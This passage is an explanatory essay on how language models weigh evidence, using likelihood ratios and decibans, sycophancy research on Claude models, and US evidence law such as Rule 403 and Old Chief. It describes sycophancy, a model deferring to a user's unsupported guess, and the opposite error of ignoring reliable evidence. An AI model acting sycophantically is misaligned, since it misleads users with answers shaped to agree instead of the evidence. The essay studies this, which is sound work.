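# Teaching language models to weigh evidence by its worth and not by how much it stands out

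## What probative value and misleading salience are, and how each is measured

A language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly computing how probable each possible next word or word-part is, picking one and adding it to the text. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that companies have trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A model's answers draw on its training and on its context, which is all the text it is given when it answers, including the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, documents and search results. Some of that text stands out without bearing on the question. Researchers have asked whether models distinguish such text from relevant evidence, why they often fail to, and whether training can teach them to do so without also teaching them to ignore the context altogether.

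In an example prompt, a user asks which gas makes up most of the atmosphere of Titan, Saturn's largest moon, and offers four options: (A) argon, (B) methane, (C) nitrogen, (D) hydrogen. The prompt also includes a handbook page that gives the density of Titan's air and the average mass of its molecules but does not name the main gas. The user then tells a story about their late father, who once drove all night to see Saturn through a good telescope. The last line is "I think it's B."

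The correct answer is C. The handbook page is relevant to the question, and the story is not. The user's guess is harder to classify because its worth as evidence depends on how often this user is right about such things. A model can err by giving it too much or too little weight.

### How models are built and trained

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers then shape its behaviour with further training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers to example prompts. Preference training uses pairs of answers, with one marked as better. A widely used form, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one while keeping the model close to its starting point.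 In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, the answers are scored, and the parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from human raters, a second model that imitates them, or an automatic check such as an answer key.

Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace does not necessarily mention everything that influenced the answer. Inside the model, text passes through a stack of layers, each containing small units called attention heads. For each position in the text, an attention head computes how strongly to draw on every earlier position, then carries information forward from the positions that score high. Attention heads can therefore carry information from the letter "B" in the user's last line to the position where the model produces its answer.

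### The likelihood ratio

The probative value of a piece of information is how much it should change the odds that a claim is true, given what one already knows. The usual measure of it is the likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, connects the ratio to belief. In its odds form it reads:

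posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its rival, so a claim with a 75% chance has odds of 3 to 1. Prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Lawyers took up the measure largely through Lempert's *Modeling Relevance* (1977), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021). The article works through a criminal trial in which the odds of guilt start at 1 to 1. Evidence then proves that the culprit left type A blood at the scene, that the defendant has type A blood, and that half of the possible suspects do too. A match was certain if the defendant is guilty, but had a probability of one half if someone else did it. The ratio of these probabilities is 1 divided by 0.5, or 2, so the odds of guilt rise to 2 to 1, a probability of about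 67%.

Lempert's second case has a ratio of exactly 1. The suspects all come from a town where one voter in ten supports the liberal candidate, and the prosecution shows that the defendant is one of those supporters. This may anger a conservative jury, but unless liberals commit this crime more often than other people, a guilty defendant and an innocent one each have a one-in-ten chance of being a liberal, so the evidence should not change the odds of guilt. The story about the user's father in the Titan prompt also has a ratio of 1, because the user would have been as likely to tell it whichever gas was the right answer.

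Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. Lempert supposes that one criminal assailant in 500 is a heroin addict, compared with one in 1,000 people who never commit assault. Although addiction is rare among assailants in this example, learning that a defendant is an addict should double the odds of guilt. If the rate among non-assailants were one in 250, the same fact should halve the odds.

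### Weight of evidence and the deciban

Likelihood ratios multiply, so a long series of clues is easier to follow with logarithms, which add. Alan Turing used them this way in British codebreaking around 1941, as his statistical assistant I. J. Good later recounted. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, traces the phrase "weight of evidence" for the logarithm of the ratio to an 1878 paper by the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Good had also written about the subject in his 1950 book, *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*. Turing named the unit for a factor of ten the "ban", after the town of Banbury, where the codebreakers' scoring sheets were printed. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, by analogy with the decibel. Weight of evidence in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

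A ratio of 1 gives 0 decibans, a ratio of 2 gives about 3, and a ratio of 10 gives 10. Evidence against a claim has a negative weight. One deciban is a factor of about 5/4, which Good thought was close to the smallest difference in evidence that a person can sense. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) scores language models' changes of belief in decibans.

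Good's later survey, *Weight of Evidence*, argues for measuring evidence by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio instead of the rise in probability. The argument starts from two requirements that seem hard to reject. The strength of evidence should depend only on how probable the evidence is if the claim is true and how probable it is if the claim is false. The final probability of the claim should depend only on that strength and on the claim's initial probability. Good shows that any measure that meets both requirements must rise and fall with the likelihood ratio, and that the logarithm is the natural choice if the strengths of separate items are also to add up. The rise in probability does not meet the requirements. A rise of 25 points can take a claim from 50% to 75% or from 75% to certainty, which can hardly be equal amounts of support, and it is impossible for a claim that starts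 at 90%.

Many experiments on models report changes in percentage points, which can make a cue look weak simply because the model was already confident. Evidence worth 6.5 decibans raises the probability of a claim from 10% to 33%, from 50% to 82%, or from 90% to 98%.

### The Titan prompt, worked through

Suppose the model, given the question and the handbook page, assigns a probability of 70% to C and 10% each to A, B and D. The user then says the answer is B. We know from past questions that this user is right 60% of the time and that their wrong answers are spread evenly across the incorrect options.

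If B is true, the chance that the user says B is 0.60. If C is true, the user errs with probability 0.40 and a third of those errors land on B, so the chance that the user says B is about 0.133. The likelihood ratio of B over C is 0.60 divided by 0.133, or 4.5, which is a weight of 6.5 decibans. The odds of B against C therefore rise from 1:7 to 4.5:7. The likelihood ratio of B over A and over D is also 4.5, so the odds of B against all the other answers combined rise from 1:9 to 4.5:9, which gives B a probability of one in three. The probability of C falls to about 52%. The model should take the user more seriously than before but still answer C.

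*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) gives the general rule for a source of known reliability. If the source is right with probability r and there are n options, the likelihood ratio in favour of the option it proposes is (n − 1)r/(1 − r). With four options, the warranted result depends on the user's record as follows.

| User's accuracy | Likelihood ratio, B over C | Weight in decibans | B should be | C should be |
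|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | −4.8 | 4% | 75% |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 10% | 70% |
| 60% | 4.5 | 6.5 | 33% | 52% |
| 70% | 7 | 8.5 | 44% | 44% |
| 95% | 57 | 17.6 | 86% | 11% |

A user who is right 25% of the time on four-option questions does no better than chance, so their suggestion of B should not change the model's probabilities. If the user does worse than chance, the suggestion is evidence against B. When the user is right 70% of the time, B is as likely as the model's original answer, and above 70% the model should switch to B.

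The additive form puts the effects of the handbook page and the user's guess on one scale. Suppose that before reading the page, the model gave C a probability of 40% and each other option 20%. The odds of C over B were then 2 to 1, or 3.0 decibans. The page raised the odds to 7 to 1, a weight of 5.4 decibans, and the user's guess subtracted 6.5. That leaves 1.9 decibans, or odds of about 1.56 to 1, which corresponds to the 52% for C and 33% for B in the table.

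The assumption that errors spread evenly across the wrong answers is a simplification, and it is doubtful for the Titan question. Methane is a natural wrong guess because Titan is well known for its methane lakes. If three quarters of this user's mistakes go to methane when the answer is nitrogen, the chance of hearing "B" when C is true is 0.30, the ratio falls from 4.5 to 2, and the weight drops to 3 decibans. Kawada and Kellis's general formula includes both the source's reliability and how surprising the particular error would be, so an answer that would be a common mistake deserves less credence than one that would be an unusual mistake from the same person.

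Their formula also implies that the warranted shift does not depend on how plausible the model found B beforehand, because the prior odds already include that judgment. A model that discounts the user's guess because B looked unlikely counts the same doubt twice.

### Misleading salience as the excess shift

Misleading salience is how much further a piece of information moves a judgment than its probative value warrants. To measure it, a researcher runs the prompt with and without the information and records the model's odds of one answer against another each time. The change in those odds, expressed in decibans, is the observed shift. Subtracting the information's weight of evidence from this shift gives the excess, which is the measure of misleading salience.

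If the user with the 60% record moves the model to 60% on B and 30% on C, the odds of B against C have risen from 1:7 to 2:1, a factor of 14, or 11.5 decibans. The evidence was worth 6.5 decibans, so about 5 decibans of the shift are misleading salience. The model has behaved as though the user were right 82% of the time. When the item has no probative value, as with a guess from a user who does no better than chance, the whole shift is misleading salience. The story about the father doesn't point to any option but may make errors more common, so researchers usually measure such material by how much it lowers accuracy.

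The same excess can do more harm when the evidence is weak. Lempert compares a jury that reads 2-to-1 evidence as 20 to 1 with a jury that reads 100-to-1 evidence as 1,000 to 1. Both juries overweight the evidence by 10 decibans, but the first error may well decide a close case, while the second usually doesn't change the verdict. He concludes that courts have most reason to exclude misleading evidence when its true ratio is near 1. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, U.S. federal courts weigh the probative value of evidence against dangers such as misleading the jury.

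Researchers measure the observed shift in several ways, which differ in what they can detect. Kawada and Kellis read the probability that a model assigns to each answer directly from its output, with and without the outside message. Igoe and colleagues ask the model to state a probability after each new piece of evidence. The most common method is cruder and counts how often the final answer changes. In the Titan example, B has to gain 8.5 decibans to overtake C. If the user's guess moved the model by 8 decibans, the answer would stay the same, and the count would not reflect the excess over the 6.5 decibans the guess was worth. If the answer does change, the count shows only that the excess was at least 2 decibans.

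Determining the warranted shift poses a different difficulty because it requires knowing how reliable the source is. Experimenters can state the source's track record in the prompt. In one experiment in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026), the prompt gives the percentage of earlier questions on which the source was correct. Prompts in ordinary use don't include this information, so the model has to estimate reliability from the rest of the context.

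### Two opposite errors

Sycophancy is giving a user's stated view more weight than the support offered for it deserves. A common explanation is that training on human approval rewards agreement, because people and the models that imitate their ratings tend to score an answer higher when it agrees with the user. Shapira and colleagues accept that training has this effect but think the explanation focuses too much on the user. They argue that models revise their answers in response to all sorts of information in their context, which is generally useful, and that sycophancy occurs when a user's unsupported assertion has too much influence.

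If they are right, a model can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its first answer when the context gives it good reason to change. Suppose the user with the 95% record says B, and the model raises its probability for B only to 20%, with C at 60%. The observed shift is 3.7 decibans, but the evidence warranted 17.6, so the model failed to use about 14 decibans of good evidence.

Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the answer is 127. A model that always defers to the tool repeats all its mistakes, while a model that never defers loses the tool's help on sums it cannot do alone. Good's survey provides a general theorem that explains the second problem. By one's own reckoning, correctly weighed new evidence leads on average toward the truth and never away from it, so ignoring the context is safe only for a model with nothing to learn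 from it.

Suppose the model's 70% is well founded, so that its first choice is right on 70% of such questions, and that the user's errors are unrelated to the model's. If the model copies a user who is right 25% of the time, its accuracy falls from 70% to 25%. If it ignores a user who is right 95% of the time, its accuracy stays at 70%, when copying the user would have raised it to 95%.

A large share of sycophancy tests contain only wrong cues. The experimenter takes questions that the model answers correctly, adds a user who favours a wrong option, and counts how often the model switches to it. Changing the answer is always wrong on these tests, so a model that ignores every user, document and tool gets a perfect score. For a user who is right 95% of the time, the test would include only the 5% of cases where the user is wrong, and a model that rightly trusts this user would score zero.

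Shapira and colleagues found this problem in practice in two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They measured how often each model adopted an answer when the user endorsed it, and how often when the endorsement came from a source described as trustworthy, such as an expert, a textbook or a lookup result. On half the questions, the model had started out wrong and the prompt endorsed the correct answer, so changing its answer was sometimes an improvement. Opus 5 followed the user 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time, which makes Opus 5 much better by the usual standard. But Opus 5 followed the trustworthy source only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

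Sonnet 5 does not necessarily weigh evidence well, since its 78% rate of deferring to an unsupported guess is high. Opus 5's two rates differ by only six points, which suggests that much of its apparent robustness is a general reluctance to change its answer. Instructing the models to resist the user's opinion had a similar effect within a single model: uptake from the trustworthy source fell along with uptake from the user, and the two drops were closely linked. A test therefore needs both kinds of cue to show whether a method is selective, meaning that it makes a model resist bad cues while still following good evidence.

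### Why the outcome does not settle whether an update was warranted

Shapira and colleagues judge whether a change of answer was justified by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer proved right. Good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and a baseless assertion is sometimes true. Judging by the result would rely on the answer key, which the model could not have used.

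For example, after the user with the 60% record guesses B, B has a one-in-three chance of being right and C has slightly better than even odds. Staying with C is warranted, although over many such cases the answer will be B a third of the time. A grader who looked only at the cases where the answer was B would call the model stubborn and praise one that always gives in.

Outcomes are useful across many cases, though one outcome cannot show whether a particular change of mind was warranted. We learn from past outcomes that a user is right 60% of the time, and we can use outcomes to check the whole procedure. Across many cases where the warranted probability of B was 33%, B should turn out true in about a third.

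### Objections to the measure

Legal scholars have argued for half a century over whether probability theory describes the value of evidence. *Bayes Wars Redivivus*, by Park, Tillers and colleagues, records ten of them continuing the debate. Several of the difficulties they discuss also apply to language models.

The hardest problem to resolve is the choice of reference class. A likelihood ratio depends on frequencies, which vary with the group being counted. Lempert's blood evidence was worth a factor of 2 because half of the suspects had type A blood, but he notes that the suspects might be everyone in the country, everyone in one locality, or only the men there, and the proportion may differ between these groups. The user's 60% has the same weakness. It may be a record over all questions, while the figure might be 80% on astronomy questions and 40% on questions where the user disagrees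 with a textbook. By the formula above, a record of 80% is worth 10.8 decibans, which would justify switching to B, and a record of 40% is worth 3 decibans, which would not.

How probable a hypothesis is after new evidence depends on the prior odds as well as the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defendant who matches crime-scene traces that one innocent person in twenty would also match, which makes the likelihood ratio 20. If the culprit could be any of 10,000 townspeople, the defendant has about one chance in 500 of being the source of the traces. If investigators have already narrowed the field to 100 people, the same match makes the chance about one in six.

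No formula picks the right reference class. Good argues that probabilities always presuppose background information, and that a careful judge will estimate the same odds in more than one way and look for inconsistencies. Sometimes the choice of class doesn't change the answer. In the Titan example, B overtakes C only if the user's accuracy exceeds 70%, so C is the right answer if every sensible class puts that accuracy between 40% and 65%. Where nobody has usable frequencies, Lempert would call the evidence "relevance unknown" rather than strong or irrelevant, and he considers that a fair reason for a court to exclude it. A designed experiment avoids most of this problem because the experimenter decides what the source's record is and which questions it covers.

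An item of evidence can also add less than it would on its own because it overlaps with another. In another of Lempert's examples, the odds of guilt are 1 to 100 before a defendant's thumbprint is found on the murder weapon. The print is 500 times as likely if the defendant is guilty, so the odds rise to 5 to 1. Then the prosecution offers a print of the defendant's index finger, which would have been just as strong on its own. It adds almost nothing to the thumbprint, because anyone who has held a gun and left one print is likely to have left another, guilty or not. Multiplying by 500 again would wrongly raise the odds to 2,500 to 1.

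Courts have made this mistake. At the British trial of Sally Clark, whose two infant sons had died, a paediatrician put the chance of one natural sudden death in such a family at 1 in 8,543 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring the figure assumes the deaths were unrelated, but a shared genetic or environmental cause could well have linked them. The jury convicted her, and an appeal court later overturned the conviction.

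Lempert's remedy is to treat overlapping items as one. The judge estimates the probability of finding both prints if the defendant is guilty and the probability of finding both if not, then divides the first by the second. Overlap is also why the definition of probative value includes what one already knows. If the user in the Titan prompt based an opinion on the same handbook page the model has read, the guess adds less than the user's general record suggests. Similarly, five web pages that copy one press release are together worth about as much as the press release. The remedy is sound, but it requires knowing where each source got its information, which a prompt often does not reveal.

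A final objection is that the numbers are guesses that look more precise than they are. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued in 1971 that using formal probability in the courtroom would dehumanize the trial and let evidence that is easy to quantify overshadow evidence that is not. Lempert agreed that jurors should not calculate with the likelihood ratio, but defended it as a way to think clearly about what evidence is worth. Defenders of the approach add that a range of values can replace a single figure when little is known. The objection is weaker for experiments on models, because the source's known reliability provides a definite standard against which to compare what the model did.

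### What developers say they want

The companies that build the leading models have published guidelines for how those models should behave, and these address both sides of the problem. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should avoid being sycophantic, as part of its concern for the user's wellbeing. They class documents, search results and tool outputs as "conversational inputs". Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. It should treat instructions inside such material as information, not as commands. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note that the email contains them and then act on what the user wants. This guidance to weigh sources by their reliability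 is close in spirit to the likelihood ratio, and it rules out disregarding documents wholesale.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced on October 29, 2026 that the company had reorganized its Model Spec around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows and what it is uncertain about. A new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how conversations, memories and other evidence in the context should inform the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. The Titan prompt involves a different use of context, and a model has to distinguish the two, because "I think it's B" is excellent evidence of what the user believes but much weaker evidence about Titan's atmosphere.

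In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) goes through the changes line by line. He discusses sycophancy under its own heading and finds the new version similar in outlook to the old. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them what to do in a difficult case. In the Titan prompt, the difficult cases are the users whose accuracy is near 70%.

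## How evidence law balances proof against prejudice

Courts in the United States follow written rules for information that may influence a decision more than it should. Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975, which govern what a jury in a federal court may hear. The drafting committee attached explanatory notes, which courts rely on to interpret the rules. *Article IV. Relevance and Its Limits* (2023), in the United States Code, contains the rules on relevance and their notes.

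### A judge's decision, step by step

Suppose prosecutors charge a man with stabbing his neighbour to death, and he says the neighbour fell on the knife. The prosecution wants to show the jury a colour photograph of the body, which has six wounds, but the defence objects.

The judge starts with relevance. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact more or less probable and that fact matters to the case. Any likelihood ratio other than 1 meets this standard. Six wounds are much harder to explain by a fall than by an attack, so the photograph is relevant. The drafters made the standard easy to meet because a case consists of many small pieces of evidence, and they quoted an older textbook: "A brick is not a wall." Rule 402 admits relevant evidence unless another rule, a statute or the Constitution provides otherwise, and it excludes irrelevant evidence. The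 story about the user's father in the Titan prompt would be excluded at this step.

The judge then considers what the photograph adds to the other proof. If a pathologist will testify to six wounds and the defence accepts the number, the photograph adds little. It is still relevant, because Rule 401 covers undisputed facts too, but the drafters wrote in their note to Rule 403 that judges may consider other means of proof.

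Rule 403 lets a judge exclude evidence if certain dangers "substantially" outweigh its probative value. These dangers are unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury, undue delay, wasting time and needless repetition. The drafters defined unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", commonly but not always an emotional one. Damage to one side is not enough, since a truthful confession is very damaging and is excellent evidence. The photograph might be unfairly prejudicial because it could make jurors so angry that they want to punish someone, whether or not the prosecution has ruled out a fall.

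A milder remedy is a limiting instruction. Rule 105 covers evidence that is admissible for one purpose or against one party but not another. If a party asks, the judge must restrict the evidence to its proper scope and instruct the jury accordingly. The judge could tell jurors to use the photograph only to decide how the wounds were caused. The case for exclusion is stronger the less the judge expects the instruction to work. The drafters' note to Rule 105, in the United States Code (2010), cites *Bruton v. United States* (1968), in which one defendant's confession also implicated his co-defendant. The Supreme Court held that a limiting instruction did not effectively protect the co-defendant.

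### How "substantially" tilts the test

Because of the word "substantially", the jury hears the evidence even when the danger is slightly greater than the value or the judge cannot tell which is greater. Rule 609 is stricter when a criminal defendant testifies and the prosecution wants to discredit him with an earlier conviction for a crime that did not involve dishonesty. The judge admits the conviction only if its value in showing that he is untruthful outweighs the prejudice. Furman (2026) writes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee responsible for proposing changes voted 7 to 2 in May 2026 to recommend requiring that the value "substantially" outweigh the prejudice. The committee had found many courts admitting convictions that were similar to the crime charged or otherwise inflammatory.

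| How the judge sees the item | Rule 403 | Rule 609, defendant testifying | Rule 609 as proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger far greater than value | Exclude | Exclude | Exclude |
| Danger slightly greater | Admit | Exclude | Exclude |
| Value slightly greater | Admit | Admit | Exclude |
| Value far greater | Admit | Admit | Admit |

A court that excluded everything that could mislead a jury would make the same mistake as a model that ignores its whole context. Lempert points out that excluding strong evidence can prevent a party from making a case that is powerful on a fair reading. He would rather give jurors the information they need to weigh such evidence properly.

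The drafters settled part of the balance in advance for evidence of a person's other crimes and bad acts. Rule 404(b) forbids using such evidence to show that someone has a bad character and therefore probably acted badly this time. The judge may admit the same evidence for another purpose, such as proving motive, intent, identity or the absence of an accident, but still applies Rule 403. Lempert's example is the English "brides in the bath" trial, in which evidence of other drownings bore strongly on whether the drowning at issue was accidental.

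### *Old Chief v. United States*

In 1993 police arrested Johnny Lynn Old Chief after a fight that involved at least one gunshot. Federal prosecutors charged him with assault with a dangerous weapon, using a firearm in relation to a violent crime, and possessing a gun despite an earlier felony conviction. For the last charge they had to prove that he had been convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, other than certain business offences and minor state crimes. Old Chief had been convicted of assault causing serious bodily injury and sentenced to five years.

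Old Chief offered to admit that he had a qualifying conviction and asked the judge to keep the name and nature of the crime from the jury. The prosecutor refused, and the judge allowed the refusal. The jury saw the court record of the earlier assault and found Old Chief guilty on all counts. An appeals court upheld the verdict, but in *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 in his favor and sent the case back.

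Justice David Souter, writing for the majority, agreed with the prosecution that the name of the crime was relevant. Assault causing serious injury is one of the felonies that count under the statute, so a record naming it made it more probable that Old Chief belonged to the forbidden class. The harder question was how much probative value the name had under Rule 403. Souter concluded that a judge should compare an item of evidence with the available substitutes and discount its probative value when a substitute proves as much with less danger of unfair prejudice. If judges assessed each item alone, he reasoned, a party could offer the most prejudicial version of every proof at no risk, because it could still use a milder version if the judge excluded the first.

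Old Chief's admission was such a substitute. The statute treated all qualifying felonies alike, though one lower court had described them as ranging from possession of undersized lobsters to aggravated murder, so his admission covered everything the prosecution had to prove on this point. Once jurors had it, the record would add almost nothing, much as the second fingerprint in Lempert's example adds almost nothing to the first. But the danger of prejudice was considerable, because the earlier crime and one of the new charges were both assaults. Jurors might infer that a man who had hurt someone before had probably done it again, or decide that he belonged in prison whether or not he had.

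The prosecution's best argument was that this reasoning could let defendants keep out the evidence for a whole case by admitting one fact after another. Souter accepted that prosecutors may usually refuse such offers, because "a syllogism is not a story." An account of a shooting can show both how the victim died and what the gunman intended, and jurors who notice a gap may wonder what they are not hearing. But Old Chief's status as a felon came from an earlier judgment and was not part of the story of the 1993 fight. The Court limited its holding to proof of felon status.

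Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the prejudice was not unfair because the record directly proved an element of the crime. She said that courts convict people of particular offences, not of "a felony" in the abstract. A murder jury likewise learns the victim's name, though it does not strictly need to. Jurors who hear of an unnamed felony may wonder what it was, or why this man's possession of a gun was illegal. She also argued that the Constitution requires the government to prove every element, and that a defendant cannot remove that burden by conceding one. Souter's position leaves the burden in place, because he treated the admission as evidence for the jury. Both opinions rely on legal commentary and intuition, not experiments, for their claims about how jurors interpret a gap in the evidence.

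O'Connor added that a limiting instruction could cure any remaining harm, and that the trial judge had given one. Errors in that instruction undercut her argument. The judge told jurors not to consider the earlier conviction as evidence of guilt. Taken literally, this would have forced them to acquit on the gun charge, because the conviction was part of what made possession a crime. He also told them they could use the conviction to judge Old Chief's credibility as a witness, but Old Chief never testified. Souter pointed out both errors and blamed Old Chief at least as much as the judge, because Old Chief had apparently asked for such an instruction.

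### Two kinds of prejudice

The record of the earlier assault could have hurt Old Chief in two ways. Jurors might have thought it proved more about the new assault than it did. Or they might have judged its weight correctly and still convicted him on weaker proof than they would demand against someone else. Courts often call both effects prejudice, but Lempert calls the first an estimation problem and keeps "prejudice" for the second.

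His example of an estimation problem is a guilty plea that the defendant later withdrew, which Rule 410 keeps from the jury. Jurors might put the chance that a guilty person pleads guilty between 0.1 and 0.9, and the chance that an innocent person does at 0.001, which gives a likelihood ratio between 100 and 900. But the defendant also withdrew the plea, and innocent people who plead guilty are more likely to do that than guilty people are. If half of the innocent people who plead guilty withdraw the plea, compared with one in twenty of the guilty, the true ratio is between 10 and 90. Jurors who ignored the withdrawal would overrate the evidence by a factor of ten, or 10 decibans.

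Lempert models the second effect by asking how much a juror would regret each kind of mistake. Suppose a juror would regret convicting an innocent person ten times as much as acquitting a guilty one. If *p* is the probability of guilt, the expected regret is 10(1 − *p*) for a conviction and *p* for an acquittal, so the juror should convict only if *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. If the juror then learns that the defendant has a criminal record, a wrongful conviction may seem less terrible, because the defendant already bears the stigma of being a felon. If the juror would now regret it only five times as much as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold falls to 5/6, or about 83%.

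If the evidence puts the probability of guilt at 87% in either case, this juror would acquit a defendant with a clean record but convict one with a criminal record, because the record lowers the odds the juror requires for conviction from 10:1 to 5:1. This helps the prosecution as much as new evidence worth 3 decibans would, although the juror has learned nothing that changes the probability of guilt.

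Evidence of liability insurance can have this effect even when jurors don't misjudge how much it proves. Few jurors would think insurance makes a driver careless, but jurors may worry less about wrongly finding against a driver whose insurer will pay.

To distinguish the two effects, an experimenter needs both the decision-maker's estimate of the probability of guilt and the verdict. If a prejudicial detail raises the estimate too far, it has misleading salience, which the excess shift measures. If the estimate stays at 87% while the verdict changes from acquittal to conviction, the detail has lowered the standard of proof. The two effects may be hard to separate in real jurors. Lempert suspects that people willing to convict on thin evidence often hide this from themselves by exaggerating how strong the evidence is.

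### Three reasons for keeping evidence out

Hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts, is a standard example of unreliable evidence because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. Rule 702 requires expert testimony to rest on reliable methods. Furman's committee drafted a Rule 707 that would apply similar requirements to the output of artificial intelligence when a party offers it without an expert, but in May 2026 it set the draft aside for further study.

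Other evidence is sound but likely to mislead. The photograph of the six wounds, for example, is accurate, but it may lead jurors to the wrong conclusion.

Courts also exclude some accurate and useful evidence for policy reasons. A murder weapon is relevant even if police found it in an illegal search, but the drafters' note to Rule 402 gives unlawful searches as an example of a constitutional limit on relevant evidence. *Binding Hercules* (Wittlin, 2023) describes several such rules. Conversations between lawyers and clients stay private so that clients will speak frankly. Repairs made after an accident are inadmissible as proof of fault so that owners will not delay them.

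A perfectly rational decision-maker would not need the first two kinds of exclusion, because it would give an unreliable statement the small weight it deserves and would not let a photograph sway it. The policy exclusions would still bind it and, by design, make its decisions less accurate. The same distinction matters when someone tells a language model to ignore a document. The model may reasonably let an unreliable document shift its answer a little, but if the document is confidential and the model must not use it, any shift is a failure, even one that makes the answer more accurate.

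A single rule can have more than one of these justifications. The ban on evidence of withdrawn guilty pleas keeps jurors from misjudging how much a plea proves. It also protects the right to withdraw a plea, which would be worth little if the prosecution could still show the plea to the jury.

### Criticisms of the balancing test

One criticism is that judges are weighing things that have no common scale. Probative value concerns what is true, unfair prejudice concerns how people react, and wasted time is different from both. Lempert's model partly answers this by expressing the first two as effects on the verdict, but no judge can measure a juror's regret, and the model does not cover delay. Souter's comparison of substitutes is more practical. When two items prove the same thing and only one is inflammatory, the judge can choose between them without knowing how much prejudice a given amount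 of proof is worth.

Critics also complain that appeal courts seldom correct mistakes. A defendant who challenges a Rule 403 ruling has to show that the judge abused their discretion, and under *Old Chief* it is not enough to point to other proof the prosecution could have used. Lempert found that when the probative value of evidence was clear, appeal courts usually upheld its admission without weighing that value against the prejudice. The Supreme Court has seldom examined the rule, according to the article *Rule 403* (1997). A defendant can appeal a Rule 609 ruling only after testifying, so few of these rulings reach a higher court.

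Defenders of this deference usually point out that the trial judge has heard the witnesses and must rule before knowing how the trial will unfold. Souter warned appeal courts against judging such rulings by hindsight. These are fair reasons to tolerate some errors, but deference also means that two judges can rule differently on similar evidence and both be upheld. Fixed rules such as 404(b) reduce this inconsistency but are less flexible.

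A third complaint is that the rules rest on a low opinion of jurors. Wittlin quotes the evidence scholar Charles McCormick, who wrote in 1931 of their "limited educational and intellectual equipment". Another scholar, Dale Nance, justifies exclusionary rules without relying on distrust of jurors, arguing that they push lawyers to bring the best evidence they reasonably can. Wittlin replies that judges have many of the same weaknesses. In the studies she reviews, judges did better than laypeople on some tasks but also showed hindsight bias and anchoring, the tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it. She concludes that the rules should bind judges as well as jurors. Her reply answers the complaint that the rules are condescending, but it does not show that each rule corrects a real error. Wittlin concedes that it is far from clear whether some rules, such as the ban on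 hearsay, do so.

### Screening evidence out and discounting it

In a jury trial, the judge decides which evidence to exclude and the jurors decide the case, ideally without learning about the excluded evidence. In a trial without a jury, the judge does both jobs.

In *Gulf States Utilities Company v. Ecodyne Corporation* (1981), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered whether a judge should exclude prejudicial evidence in a trial without a jury. A power company had sued the builder of a cooling tower that failed. The trial judge refused to consider evidence that similar towers had failed, because it would prejudice a jury and he believed he should not hear what a jury could not. The appeals court called excluding relevant evidence for unfair prejudice in such a trial "a useless procedure". It reasoned that a judge who can recognize improper inferences well enough to protect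 a jury from them can also disregard them himself.

Wittlin doubts that judges can easily disregard evidence they have excluded. Critics of applying the evidence rules to judges say that one cannot "unring the bell", and the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin adds that it would be rational for a judge to let excluded evidence affect how much they believe the remaining witnesses. Some scholars would therefore have one judge rule on admissibility and another try the case. Wittlin proposes doing this only for the most harmful evidence, to limit the cost. She includes privileged conversations because clients could become less willing to speak openly if a judge even appeared to have been influenced by one.

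A language model is like a judge sitting alone. By the time it can recognize that a story is irrelevant, the story is already in its context and can affect the answer. A developer can imitate a jury trial by having a separate program remove material before the model reads it, but that program can only keep or drop each item. In the Titan example, removing the guess of the user with the 60% record would change the model's error from 5 decibans too many to 6.5 too few. The model has to read the guess and discount it to get the answer right.

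## What jurors and judges do with evidence they are told to disregard

When a witness blurts out something inadmissible, the judge can declare a mistrial and start again with a new jury. This is costly, so judges usually tell the jurors to disregard what they heard. Appeal courts presume that jurors obey, but many lawyers doubt it. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) quotes Learned Hand, a federal judge who in 1932 called the task a "mental gymnastic" beyond the powers of jurors or anybody else.

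Psychologists study whether jurors can disregard evidence by using mock jurors, volunteers who read, hear or watch an invented trial and then give a verdict. A complete experiment has three groups. The first never sees or hears the disputed evidence, the second does and may use it, and the third does but is told to disregard it. The third group convicts as often as the first if the instruction works perfectly, and as often as the second if it has no effect.

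### The average across 48 studies

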